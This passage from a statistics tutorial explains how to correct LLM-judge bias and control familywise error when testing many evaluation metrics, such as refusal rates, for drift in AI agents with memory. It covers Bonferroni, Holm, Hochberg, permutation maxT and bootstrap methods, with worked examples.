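The repair needs human ratings for a random sample of the transcripts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use such a sample to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. Let f be the judge's score and Y the human score. With N transcripts that only the judge has scored and n that both have scored, the corrected mean is

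(average of f over the N transcripts) − (average of f − Y over the n transcripts).

Its 95 percent confidence interval is the corrected mean plus or minus

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

The first term is the uncertainty about the judge's error. Researchers would ignore it if they adjusted the scores and then proceeded as before. The method makes no assumption about how the judge errs, but the human-rated transcripts must be a random sample of those under study. For yes-or-no ratings, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected mean is unbiased at any sample size.

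In the refusal example, suppose the judge scores 1,000 late transcripts and finds refusals in 70 percent. In 100 other late transcripts that humans also rated, the judge's refusal rate is ten points below the human raters'. The corrected rate is 70 + 10 = 80 percent, which is the true rate. But its standard error is 3.9 points, barely below the 4.0 points from the 100 human ratings alone. PPI++, a refinement of the method, gives less weight to a judge that is often wrong and reduces the standard error to about 3.1 points.

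The early and late transcripts each need their own human ratings. On the first day the judge was only two points too low, so a correction based on early ratings would give a late rate of 72 percent and leave a false drop of eight points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case from a comparison of two models on biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of human ratings increased the false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. Separate ratings for each model gave the right sign, although the estimate of 14.9 points was too high. The judge was barely better than chance on one of the models, and Fiedler recommends making weaker claims in such cases, whichever correction is used.

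Arawjo recommends that people rate at least 30 randomly chosen items per condition and measure, that they rate the same items in every condition when the design is paired, and that researchers tune the judge's prompt on separate data. The squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4. At that level, adding the judge's scores helps about as much as collecting 50 percent more human ratings. Below 0.2, the judge's scores add almost nothing. In the essay study, the corrected test gave p = 0.31, and it found a difference in 5 percent of 300 random selections of essays for human rating.

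### One change score per run

The remedy for both kinds of dependence within a run is to reduce each run to one number per metric before testing anything. Krishnamachari recommends this as the safe default for experiments in general. In a drift study, the number is the change score:

change score = average late score − average early score.

Each run answers 50 questions per metric on both days but yields only one change score for that metric, however correlated the answers are. The researchers compare the ten change scores from runs with memory to the ten from the controls. Correlation within a run cannot distort the p-value, because the test uses only the variation between runs. If runs are scored daily, the averages can cover the first and last few days, provided the researchers choose the days in advance.

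The extra questions are still useful because they make each change score less noisy. Using the same questions on both days also reduces noise. Miller points out that differences in difficulty then largely cancel, and that pairing halves the variance of the change if early and late scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature (the setting that controls its randomness) to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

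More elaborate methods keep all the answers but are less reliable with few runs. Mixed-effects models estimate the variation between groups and within them separately. When Mandujano Reyes first tried one on weakly clustered data, it estimated the variation between groups as zero and so treated the answers as independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers software that resamples whole groups of observations to account for the clustering. But Arawjo found that most such resampling intervals are too narrow with fewer than 100 independent observations, and a drift study may have only 20.

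Permutation tests avoid these approximations, but they need enough runs to reach strict thresholds. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.00001 with ten runs per group and 0.0022 with six. Six runs per group can therefore never meet the Bonferroni threshold for 40 metrics, which requires at least seven. In a study without controls, the equivalent test randomly flips the signs of the change scores. Ten runs give 1,024 possible sign patterns and a smallest p-value of 0.002, so this test needs at least eleven runs to meet the same threshold.

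Researchers can fit the judge correction into the same scheme by applying the basic formula to each run on each day, using human ratings from that run and day, and then computing change scores from the corrected averages. Errors from the small samples of ratings make the change scores vary more between runs, so the test takes them into account (approximately, if the ratings are noisier in one group than in the other). This takes a lot of human rating, since 30 ratings per run and day come to 1,200 for each metric. To save work, researchers can first test all 40 metrics on the judge's raw scores and collect human ratings only for those that seem to have changed. If they still compare the corrected p-values with 0.05/40, they keep the Bonferroni guarantee, because the first step can only remove findings.

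## Bonferroni and Holm: valid under any correlation

Once every metric has a valid p-value, the simplest way to control the familywise error rate is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the permitted error α equally among the m metrics in the family, so researchers reject a null hypothesis if

p ≤ α/m.

For 40 metrics and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00125.

The proof is short. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Each of them has a chance of at most α/m of producing a p-value this small. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

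FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The union bound holds however the events are related, so the proof needs only valid p-values. The proof works for any m₀, so the control is strong. The shares can also be unequal, as long as researchers choose them before seeing the results. For example, researchers who care most about weapons requests could test that metric at 0.01 and divide the remaining 0.04 among the other 39.

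In the running example, only the five metrics in cluster A pass. Cluster B, at 0.0013, narrowly misses.

### Holm's procedure

The bound m₀ × α/m is well below α when many metrics have really changed. If ten of 40 have drifted, only 30 can produce a false finding, and 0.05/30 would be a safe threshold. Researchers do not know m₀, but Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to loosen the threshold as rejections accumulate. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the kth one to

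α/(m − k + 1).

Holm's procedure goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, stops at the first one above its threshold, and rejects all the hypotheses before it. The first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's and the later ones are looser, so Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni.

To see why this is safe, suppose Holm first rejects a true null hypothesis at step k. The k − 1 hypotheses rejected earlier were all false, and only m − m₀ false ones exist, so k − 1 ≤ m − m₀. Hence m − k + 1 ≥ m₀, so the p-value at step k was at most α/m₀. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α under any correlation.

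In the running example, cluster A takes up the first five steps. The sixth p-value is 0.0013, and its threshold is 0.05/35, or 0.00143, so cluster B now passes. Cluster C's p-value of 0.004 is above its threshold of 0.05/30, or 0.00167, so the researchers report ten metrics instead of five.

Holm's gain over Bonferroni depends on how many changes are obvious. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 43.9 percent of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 56.5 percent of the time. But when Hemerik tested 279 predictors of house prices, both methods found the same 36. Those rejections raised Holm's threshold only from 0.00018 to 0.00021, and the next smallest p-value, 0.00024, was still above it.

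Holm's small gain over Bonferroni can matter when a p-value is close to the threshold. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models in pairs on 1,497 exam questions, making 15 tests. Five pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did with either Bonferroni or Holm. In a second analysis of the same data, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Holm's threshold for the third-smallest of 15 p-values is 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so the difference would have been significant under Holm.

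### Adjusted p-values

An adjusted p-value is the smallest α at which the procedure would reject a hypothesis, so it shows how close each metric came to the threshold, which a list of rejections does not. For Bonferroni, it is m × p, capped at 1. For Holm, researchers multiply the kth smallest p-value by m − k + 1, then raise any result that is lower than the one before it to match, which preserves the order. Aickin and Gensler (1996) promoted adjusted p-values in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* because they suspected that researchers neglected Holm's procedure because it lacked them.

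| Cluster | p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.0013 | 0.052 | 0.0455 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.012 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| E to H | 0.09 or more | 1 | 1 |

Readers can compare these adjusted p-values directly to 0.05, but each one depends on the other metrics in its family. If the researchers had also measured ten stable metrics, cluster B's Holm-adjusted value would be 45 × 0.0013 = 0.0585, which is no longer significant.

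### What plain Bonferroni still offers

Holm wrote that his procedure "ought to replace" Bonferroni for testing. Plain Bonferroni still has some advantages outside testing, mainly that it gives simple confidence intervals. If researchers give each of the 40 changes a 99.875 percent interval, all 40 will contain their true values at least 95 percent of the time. With normally distributed estimates, these intervals are about 65 percent wider than ordinary 95 percent ones.

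Holm's procedure can't produce a smaller joint confidence region than Bonferroni. The region contains every combination of 40 true changes compatible with the data. To check a combination, researchers test all 40 of its values and exclude the combination if any test rejects. Holm and Bonferroni both reject at least one hypothesis exactly when the smallest p-value is at most α/m, so they exclude the same combinations.

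Bonferroni also simplifies planning. Its threshold is known in advance, so the power for one metric does not depend on the results for the other 39. By the usual normal approximation, detecting a change of one between-run standard deviation with 80 percent power takes about 16 runs per group for a single test and about 33 at a threshold of 0.00125. Holm's later thresholds depend on how many other metrics are significant. Researchers can plan the study for Bonferroni and analyse it with Holm, which always has at least as much power.

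### The price of ignoring correlation

Both methods have to be safe under the worst possible dependence, so they are stricter than necessary when metrics rise and fall together. If nothing has drifted in the running example, its eight clusters give only eight separate chances of a false finding, and Bonferroni's true FWER is

1 − (1 − 0.00125)⁸ = 1 percent.

The researchers accepted a risk of 5 percent, but their actual risk is only 1 percent. If they knew about the clusters, they could use a threshold of 0.0064 and still keep the FWER at 5 percent. A test at that threshold would have a 53 percent chance of detecting a change that a single uncorrected test detects 80 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent under Bonferroni. Holm starts from the Bonferroni threshold and has the same weakness.

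Bonferroni is much less conservative when the correlation is weaker. Mandujano Reyes also ran 2,000 simulations in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and tested all six pairs for a difference each time. Without correction, 19.2 percent of the simulations had at least one false finding, compared with the 26.5 percent expected from six independent tests. The simulated rate is lower because each model appears in three comparisons, so a chance high score affects all three. With Bonferroni, the rate was 4.2 percent, only slightly below the 4.9 percent expected from independent tests.

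### When a correction removes every finding

Strict thresholds in a small study make non-significant results hard to interpret. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on needs that a user implies but does not state. One of its three scores, Recovery, measures whether a model adds something useful after the user signals that the task is finished. The researchers correlated every pair of measures among the three scores and six standard benchmarks across 16 models, which gave 36 tests.

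Of the 36 correlations, 33 were significant both without correction and with Benjamini-Hochberg, but only 26 were with Holm. Three of Recovery's six correlations with the standard benchmarks were significant without correction and with Benjamini-Hochberg, but none were with Holm. Harfi and colleagues take this as support for their view that Recovery measures something the other benchmarks miss, though they urge caution because there were only 16 models.

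The small sample alone could explain the result. Holm stopped after 26 rejections, at a threshold of 0.05/10, or 0.005. With 16 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to meet that threshold, and Recovery's correlations averaged 0.51. If 0.51 were the true value for each benchmark, each test would have about a 22 percent chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 45 models. The six tests also share the same 16 Recovery scores, so their failures are not independent evidence.

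A direct comparison in the same paper is more convincing. The standard benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.83 on average, 0.32 higher (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.57) than their average correlation with Recovery. Recovery therefore seems to be related to the standard benchmarks, but less closely than they are to one another.

### Hochberg's procedure and the Simes test

*A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Hochberg, 1988) uses Holm's thresholds in the opposite direction. Researchers start with the largest p-value and work down until one is at or below its threshold. They reject its hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of those p-values exceed their own thresholds.

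Suppose a family consists of five refusal metrics, each with a p-value of 0.04. Holm rejects nothing, because the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.01. Hochberg rejects all five, because the largest is below 0.05. If the metrics are identical, Hochberg's answer is better, since five copies of one test need no correction. But this advantage can disappear in a larger family, as in the running example, where Hochberg finds the same ten metrics as Holm.

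Hochberg's procedure relies on the Simes test, a global test that rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed if, for at least one k, the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m. The two are connected through closed testing, a general method in which researchers reject a hypothesis only if they can also reject every group of hypotheses that contains it. Hommel (1988) showed that testing the groups with Bonferroni gives Holm's procedure. Testing them with Simes gives Hommel's own, more powerful procedure. *Hochberg Procedure Under Negative Dependence* (Gou and Tamhane, 2018) describes Hochberg's procedure as a simpler and slightly weaker version of Hommel's.

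Two unchanged metrics show why Simes needs a condition on the dependence. Holm makes an error only if at least one p-value is 0.025 or less, and the union bound limits the chance of that to 5 percent. Simes and Hochberg also make an error if both p-values lie between 0.025 and 0.05. The chance of this depends on how often the two are small together, which can vary even when each p-value is valid. In the worst case, the two p-values are never below 0.025 at the same time, but whenever one falls between 0.025 and 0.05, so does the other. The error rate is then 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 percent.

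Real metrics are unlikely to behave like this. Gou and Tamhane report that, for two one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, the Simes test is conservative if the correlation is positive and slightly exceeds its error limit if it is negative. They bound the error rate at α + α², or 5.25 percent when α is 5 percent, if the two p-values are small together no more often than independent ones would be. They also propose a version of Hochberg's procedure with slightly stricter thresholds for the second- and third-largest p-values, which is valid for certain mixtures of positive and negative dependence.

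For two-sided tests, which most drift studies need, they cite proofs that Simes is valid under standard forms of positive and negative dependence. Hochberg's procedure is therefore a reasonable choice for a small family of two-sided tests on similar metrics. Holm is safer for families that include one-sided tests on competing metrics, such as shares of a budget.

### The "effective number of tests"

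Another common approach keeps Bonferroni but divides α by an estimated number of separate tests instead of by m. One formula for this effective number divides m² by the sum of the squared correlations over all ordered pairs of metrics, including each metric with itself. In the running example, each metric has a correlation of 1 with five metrics (itself and four copies), so the sum is 200 and the effective number is 1,600/200 = 8. The threshold becomes 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and cluster C passes too. This is valid here because the 40 tests are eight tests, each repeated five times.

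In general there is no such guarantee. Hemerik points out that under some forms of dependence Bonferroni's FWER is exactly α, so any smaller divisor would push it above α. For example, suppose a wheel has a circumference of 1 and 40 evenly spaced markers. One spin sets all 40 p-values, each being the clockwise distance from a fixed point to one marker. Every p-value is valid, but neighbouring markers are 0.025 apart, so two p-values can never both be below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The chances of a false positive therefore add up without overlap, and the FWER is 40 × 0.00125 = 5 percent. Yet many of the p-values are strongly correlated, and the formula gives an effective number of about five. At a threshold of 0.05/5, or 0.01, the FWER would be 40 percent.

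Estimating the correlations from a few runs can also make the formula give too few tests. Suppose the 40 metrics are independent and the researchers have 20 runs. The estimated correlations will differ from zero by chance, which increases the sum of squared correlations. The 1,560 ordered pairs add more than 80 to a sum that should be 40, so the formula gives about 13 tests instead of 40. At a threshold of 0.05/13, the true FWER is about 14 percent. Permutation tests based on the largest statistic avoid this problem because they use the correlation in the data without reducing it to a single number.

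## Permutation tests based on the largest statistic

If researchers knew that the 40 metrics in the running example form eight clusters, they could test each metric at 0.0064 instead of Bonferroni's 0.00125. The max-statistic method, or maxT, calculates such a threshold from the data, without a list of clusters or an estimate of the correlations. Westfall and Young published it in 1993, and Hemerik describes it as by far the most popular way to control the FWER by resampling.

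A study contains a false finding exactly when the largest statistic among its unchanged metrics crosses the cutoff. So to limit the FWER, researchers only need to know how large the largest statistic tends to be when nothing has changed, which they can estimate by relabelling their runs.

### The single-step procedure

Suppose ten runs with memory and ten controls each have one change score for each of the 40 metrics. The single-step version of maxT then works as follows.

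1. For each metric, compute a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two groups' average change scores divided by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the labels "memory" and "control" among the 20 runs. Each run keeps all 40 of its change scores.
3. Recompute the 40 t-statistics and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Compare every metric's original statistic to the recorded values.

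With B shuffles, the adjusted p-value of metric j is

(1 + number of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least |tⱼ|) / (B + 1).

Researchers reject the null hypothesis if the adjusted p-value is at most 0.05. The added 1 in the formula counts the actual labelling. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which is never valid. Because the shuffling is random, an adjusted p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002 with about 10,000 shuffles, so planning for more shuffles is worthwhile.

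Dividing by the standard error puts the metrics on a common scale. Without this step, the noisiest metric would supply nearly every maximum and set the cutoff for all the others.

The shuffles have to match the way researchers assigned the runs. Suppose they paired runs that did the same tasks, randomly gave a memory to one run in each pair, and analysed the difference in change scores within each pair. Swapping the labels in a pair reverses the sign of all 40 of its differences, so researchers randomly decide for each pair whether to flip all 40 signs together, instead of shuffling labels across all runs.

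### Why each run keeps its metrics together

Suppose three runs happened to store lessons about being careful, which raised their refusal rates in all five categories of one cluster. If all three runs are in the memory group, all five metrics will seem to have drifted. In some shuffles, the same three runs land in one group again, and all five statistics become large together because each run keeps its five high scores. Such a shuffle adds one large maximum to the record, not five. The recorded maxima therefore reflect the number of separate chances for a false finding, which is eight in the running example.

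If researchers shuffled the labels separately for each metric, they would break up the clusters. The maxima would behave like those of 40 independent metrics, and the cutoff would correspond to a p-value of 0.0013, which is hardly better than Bonferroni.

*Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) gives a way to compare a maxT cutoff with a Bonferroni threshold. If the statistics are approximately normal, a cutoff of c corresponds to a threshold of 2Φ(−c) for each p-value, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A cutoff of 2.73 corresponds to a threshold of 0.0064, and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125 corresponds to a cutoff of 3.23.

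With weaker correlation, the gain is smaller. *ATHOS* (Wang, 2026) studies clinical trials that test whether a treatment helps in many overlapping subgroups of patients. Subgroups that share patients have correlated results, much like metrics from the same runs. In one HIV trial with 221 subgroups and an average correlation of 0.27, the maxT cutoff was 3.48, compared with 3.69 for Holm's first step. A cutoff of 3.48 is what about 100 independent tests would need.

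### The step-down version

Metrics that have drifted also contribute to the recorded maxima, which can only raise the cutoff. Once researchers reject a metric's null hypothesis, they no longer need to guard against a false finding on that metric. In the step-down version, they remove the rejected metrics, recompute each shuffle's maximum from the remaining metrics, and compare those metrics to the new, lower cutoff. They repeat this until a step produces no new rejections. The single-step and step-down versions are related in the same way as Bonferroni and Holm.

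In the running example, with enough runs and shuffles, the single-step cutoff corresponds to a p-value of

1 − 0.95^(1/8) = 0.0064.

Clusters A, B and C pass. Five clusters remain, so the next cutoff corresponds to a p-value of 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 0.0102. Cluster D has a p-value of 0.012, so it fails. The researchers therefore report 15 metrics, compared with ten under Holm and five under Bonferroni.

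| Cluster | p-value | Holm-adjusted | Single-step maxT | Step-down maxT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| B | 0.0013 | 0.0455 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| D | 0.012 | 0.30 | 0.092 | 0.059 |
| E | 0.09 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The looser cutoff increases power. If a change gives a metric a z-statistic with a mean of 3, single-step maxT detects it about 61 percent of the time and Bonferroni about 41 percent. The single-step cutoff also gives simultaneous confidence intervals, which extend 2.73 standard errors on either side of each estimate. They are 39 percent wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals, compared with 65 percent for Bonferroni's.

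*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions, the permutation threshold approaches the best single cutoff in large samples. This is the cutoff researchers would choose if they knew the true joint distribution of the p-values.

### When the error limit holds

If researchers assigned the runs at random and nothing has drifted, every labelling is equally likely, so the actual labelling has at most a 5 percent chance of being among the 5 percent with the largest maxima. This argument establishes only weak control, because it assumes that all null hypotheses are true.

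Strong control requires a condition on the unchanged metrics. In Hemerik's version, shuffling must not change the joint distribution of their statistics. Randomly assigning identical copies meets this condition if memory has no effect at all on the unchanged metrics, even if it affects the others.

The proof resembles the one for Holm. If researchers computed a cutoff from the unchanged metrics alone, the largest statistic among those metrics would exceed it at most 5 percent of the time. The cutoff they actually use at the first step is at least as high, because adding metrics can only raise a maximum. So when the largest unchanged statistic does not exceed the cutoff from the unchanged metrics alone, researchers reject no unchanged metric at the first step. All the unchanged metrics then remain at the second step, and the same argument applies there and at every later step.

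Many papers state the condition as subset pivotality, which means that the statistics of any set of true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Researchers can then simulate the case where no metric has drifted and use the result when some have. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) gives a short proof that subset pivotality implies strong control. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the 2011 optimality paper notes.

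Shuffling three groups together, a common choice in drift studies, can violate these conditions. Suppose researchers compare runs with no memories, neutral memories and memories of a user's habit, as Dabas and colleagues did. If they shuffle all the labels at once, runs with the habit end up in the other two groups. When the habit has a large effect, the shuffled data no longer show how much runs with neutral memories and runs with none would differ by chance. A safe alternative is to run maxT separately for each of the three comparisons, shuffling only the two groups involved and using a level of 0.05/3 each time.

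The other choice is to adjust every metric using data from all of them. For example, researchers may subtract each run's average across the 40 metrics from its scores to remove a general tendency to agree. If memory raises ten metrics by four points, this average rises by one point, so the adjusted scores of the other 30 fall by one point. Wang describes the same problem in trials, where an adjustment fitted to all the patients' outcomes leaves exact control only when the treatment has no effect on anyone.

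### Unequal variances

Memory can make runs more varied without changing their average. One run may learn to be cautious and another to be bold, leaving the average refusal rate unchanged. The two groups are then not exchangeable, and shuffling runs between them can give a wrong estimate of the size of the chance errors.

Suppose ten runs with memory have a standard deviation of 2 and 30 controls have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the difference between the averages is 4/10 + 1/30 = 0.43. Shuffling moves most of the highly variable runs into the larger group, which lowers the variance to about 4/30 + 1/10 = 0.23. A test of the raw difference at the 5 percent level would therefore produce a false finding about 15 percent of the time. If both groups had ten runs, the two variances would be equal.

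For a single metric, Welch's t-statistic largely solves this problem because it estimates each group's variance separately. But maxT also depends on the correlations between metrics, which Welch's statistic does not correct. Wang gives an example with ten subgroups that share a core of patients, and twice as many treated patients as controls. The treatment has no average effect in any subgroup, but it makes outcomes more variable in the core and less variable elsewhere. The true correlation between subgroup results is 0.35, but the shuffled data behave as if it were 0.65. The cutoff is therefore too low, and the FWER is 3.5 percent instead of the intended 2.5 percent. With 50 subgroups and three treated patients per control, the FWER reaches 6.4 percent.

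Wang proves that the error disappears in large samples when the two groups are the same size. Drift researchers choose how many runs to put in each group, so they can easily avoid the problem by making the groups equal.

### Asymmetric changes and shuffled checkpoints

A study without controls has no group labels to shuffle, so researchers flip the signs of the change scores instead. This requires the runs to be independent and their change scores to be symmetric around zero when a metric has not drifted. Changes in refusal rates near 100 percent can easily be asymmetric, because the rates have much more room to fall than to rise.

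As an extreme case, suppose a run's refusal rate has a 90 percent chance of rising by one point and a 10 percent chance of falling by nine points. The average change is zero, but in a study of six runs, the chance that all six rates rise is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. The sign-flipping test then gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.03, so it reports drift in more than half of such studies.

Paired controls also solve this problem, because if a run with memory and its control have the same distribution, the difference between their scores is symmetric around zero, even when the scores themselves are skewed.

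Researchers also sometimes shuffle the checkpoints of one run to test whether its early and late scores differ. This fails because successive scores are correlated. With 30 daily scores and the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, the averages of the first and last 15 days will often differ even if the agent has no long-term drift. Shuffling the days removes the correlation, so the shuffled differences are much too small. A nominal 5 percent test would give a false positive in nearly half of such runs.

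### The bootstrap version of Romano and Wolf

Romano and Wolf developed a version of maxT in 2005 that can use the bootstrap, which draws runs with replacement instead of shuffling labels. In a drift study, researchers first subtract each group's average from its change scores, so that the groups' averages no longer differ. They then draw ten runs with replacement from each group, keep all 40 scores of each drawn run together and record the largest Welch statistic. After many repetitions, they apply the step-down procedure as before.

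The bootstrap tests whether the average change differs between the groups and allows their variances to differ. But it is only approximately valid, even with perfect random assignment. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) shows that maxT needs only a restricted form of subset pivotality, which holds in large samples under suitable conditions.

The approximation can be very poor when groups are small. Wang simulated trials of 200 patients in which the treatment had no effect, and tested about 1,500 subgroups with a related bootstrap. Some subgroups had as few as five patients in one arm. When one arm was twice as large as the other, the bootstrap led to a false claim in 40 percent of the trials, at a nominal level of 2.5 percent. With equal arms, the error rate was still 14.5 percent.

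Wang's procedure, ATHOS, reports a subgroup only if the permutation and bootstrap versions both reject its null hypothesis, so a false finding requires both to wrongly reject it. In the simulation where the bootstrap was wrong 40 percent of the time, ATHOS was wrong 2.6 percent of the time. With equal arms, it had nearly the same power as the permutation version alone. The permutation version is therefore the better default for ten runs per group, and the bootstrap can serve as a second check if memory seems to have changed the variances.

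### How many runs maxT needs

With few runs, permutation tests can't produce the very small p-values that Bonferroni requires. With maxT, the adjusted p-value only has to reach 0.05, however many metrics there are.

Six pairs of runs have 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns. Reversing all the signs leaves the largest absolute statistic unchanged, so the smallest possible maxT p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. With Bonferroni, each of the 40 separate sign-flipping tests needs a p-value of 0.00125 or less, which requires at least eleven pairs.

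| Design | Bonferroni, 40 tests | maxT, any number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs, sign-flipping | 11 pairs | 6 pairs |
| Two equal groups, shuffled labels | 7 runs per group | 4 runs per group |

Hemerik illustrates the difference with data on five cars, testing at the 10 percent level whether fuel economy is related to each of ten other features. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cars. The maxT cutoff for the absolute correlation was 0.931, and two features exceeded it, with correlations of 0.953 and 0.941. The second step lowered the cutoff to 0.929, but no more features exceeded it. With separate permutation tests, the smallest p-value was 1/60. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by ten to give 1/6, which is above the 10 percent level, so neither Bonferroni nor Holm rejected any hypothesis.

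The minimum numbers in the table make a finding possible but not likely. With six pairs, the 64 sign patterns form 32 mirror-image pairs. A metric is significant only if its statistic is larger than the statistics of all metrics under the other 31 pairs of patterns. For each of the other metrics, one of these patterns gives all six differences the same sign and may produce a very large statistic by chance. There are many more such chances with forty independent metrics than with eight clusters. Six pairs might be enough to detect a very large change in a study with strongly correlated metrics, but most studies need many more pairs.

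### Rare refusals and the smallest p-value

Some behaviours, such as refusing a harmless question about cooking, occur in only a few runs. If only one of 20 runs shows any change in such a metric, its Welch statistic has an absolute value of exactly 1 under every labelling. It never produces a large maximum, so including it in maxT does not make changes in the other metrics harder to detect. Bonferroni would give it a full share of the 5 percent, leaving less for the other metrics.

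In small studies, rare or yes-or-no outcomes can instead prevent the test from detecting any change. Suppose each group has four runs, and a metric records only whether a run ever refused a certain type of harmless request, which four of the eight runs did. In two of the 70 possible labellings, all four fall into the same group. Scores within each group are then identical, so the standard error is zero and the t-statistic is infinite. If a second metric has the same problem with a different set of runs, the largest statistic is infinite in four of the 70 labellings, or 5.7 percent. No metric can then be significant at 5 percent, no matter how much it has changed.

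Wang avoids this by setting a minimum for the variance of yes-or-no outcomes and by not testing subgroups with fewer than five patients in either arm. Drift researchers can adopt similar rules, provided they choose them before seeing the results.

Researchers can also compare p-values instead of t-statistics, using the minP method. In every shuffle, they convert each metric's statistic to its own permutation p-value and record the smallest one. This treats metrics equally even if some produce extreme t-statistics much more often than others.

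But minP needs more runs than maxT. With six pairs, every metric reaches its smallest possible p-value, 2/64, under one of the 32 mirror-image pairs of sign patterns. If the 40 metrics are independent, at least one of them reaches that minimum under about 72 percent of the patterns, so a metric with a perfectly consistent change would have an adjusted p-value of about 0.72. With eight clusters it would be about 0.22, and the researchers would need nine pairs to be sure of getting below 0.05. MaxT with a minimum variance is better for a study with few runs, while minP is better if there are plenty of runs and the metrics have very different distributions.

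### Metrics measured at many checkpoints

Researchers who measure 40 metrics on each of 30 days have 1,200 possible findings, and they can take the largest statistic across all of them. Shuffling the labels keeps each run's 1,200 scores together, so it preserves the correlations between metrics and between days.

Bonferroni's threshold for 1,200 tests is 0.00004, and a permutation test needs at least nine runs per group to reach it. Scores on successive days are largely the same, so the maxT cutoff rises much less than Bonferroni's. As an extreme case, suppose each cluster's 30 days consist of four independent blocks, and the scores within a block are identical. The 1,200 tests then amount to 32 separate ones, and the maxT threshold is 0.0016. For a z-statistic with a mean of 3, power is about 44 percent with maxT and 14 percent with Bonferroni.

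The cutoff depends on the scores from all 30 days, so researchers can calculate it only after the last day. They may then report a change for any of those days, but they can't use this method to stop the study early.

Significant checkpoints also overlap. In a drift study, a change that begins on day 12 and lasts may be significant on every later day, and researchers should report it as one change. Higger (2026), in *GLOW*, applies the maximum statistic to brain scans, where the candidates are small regions nested inside larger ones. The maximum accounts for the overlap, but an effect in one region also tends to make the smaller regions inside it and the larger ones around it significant. Higger therefore adds a pruning step to pick out the region that best matches the effect.

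### How much power maxT gains over Holm

Arawjo compared 11 methods of handling multiple tests in simulations of small AI evaluations. In each simulation, 3 to 20 models answered the same 15 to 1,000 items, and each method tested every pair of models for a difference. The scores were yes-or-no results, continuous scores or ratings from 1 to 5. Arawjo ran 500 simulations for each setting. Power was the chance that the best model differed significantly from every other model.

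| Scores | FWER: Holm | FWER: Romano–Wolf | FWER: Westfall–Young | Power: Holm | Power: Romano–Wolf | Power: Westfall–Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.6% | 21.9% | 22.8% | 22.9% |
| Continuous | 3.1% | 4.0% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 39.4% | 40.5% | 40.6% |

The resampling methods brought the FWER closer to 5 percent but gained only about one percentage point of power. Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm for pairwise comparisons, gained as much power without resampling. It uses the fact that some combinations of results are impossible. For example, if models A and B differ, model C cannot be equal to both.

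These simulations compare many models on one metric, while a drift study compares two conditions on many metrics, so the correlations differ. When all models answer the same items, an item's difficulty cancels out of every difference between two models. Two comparisons that share a model typically have a correlation of about 0.5, and those that don't are almost uncorrelated. Five refusal categories that depend on the same memory may be much more strongly correlated.

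In Wang's simulations with 50 subgroups and a correlation of 0.9 between the underlying patient characteristics that define them, ATHOS detected the one true effect 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Holm with Welch tests. When the characteristics were independent, the figures were 36 and 35 percent. The gain was moderate on real data from the HIV trial, where ATHOS confirmed 188 and 73 subgroups in two comparisons and Holm confirmed 179 and 62. Hemerik reports a larger gain on riboflavin production data, where maxT rejected 74 hypotheses and Holm rejected 53.

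Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf bootstrap for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. On real benchmark data with ten yes-or-no items, the bootstrap's FWER was 7.8 percent. It can also fail in larger samples when either yes or no is rare, so Arawjo advises against it if any model has fewer than five of the rarer result. Simultaneous intervals from a bootstrap maximum performed even worse. With 15 yes-or-no items, all the intervals contained their true differences in only 78 percent of simulations.

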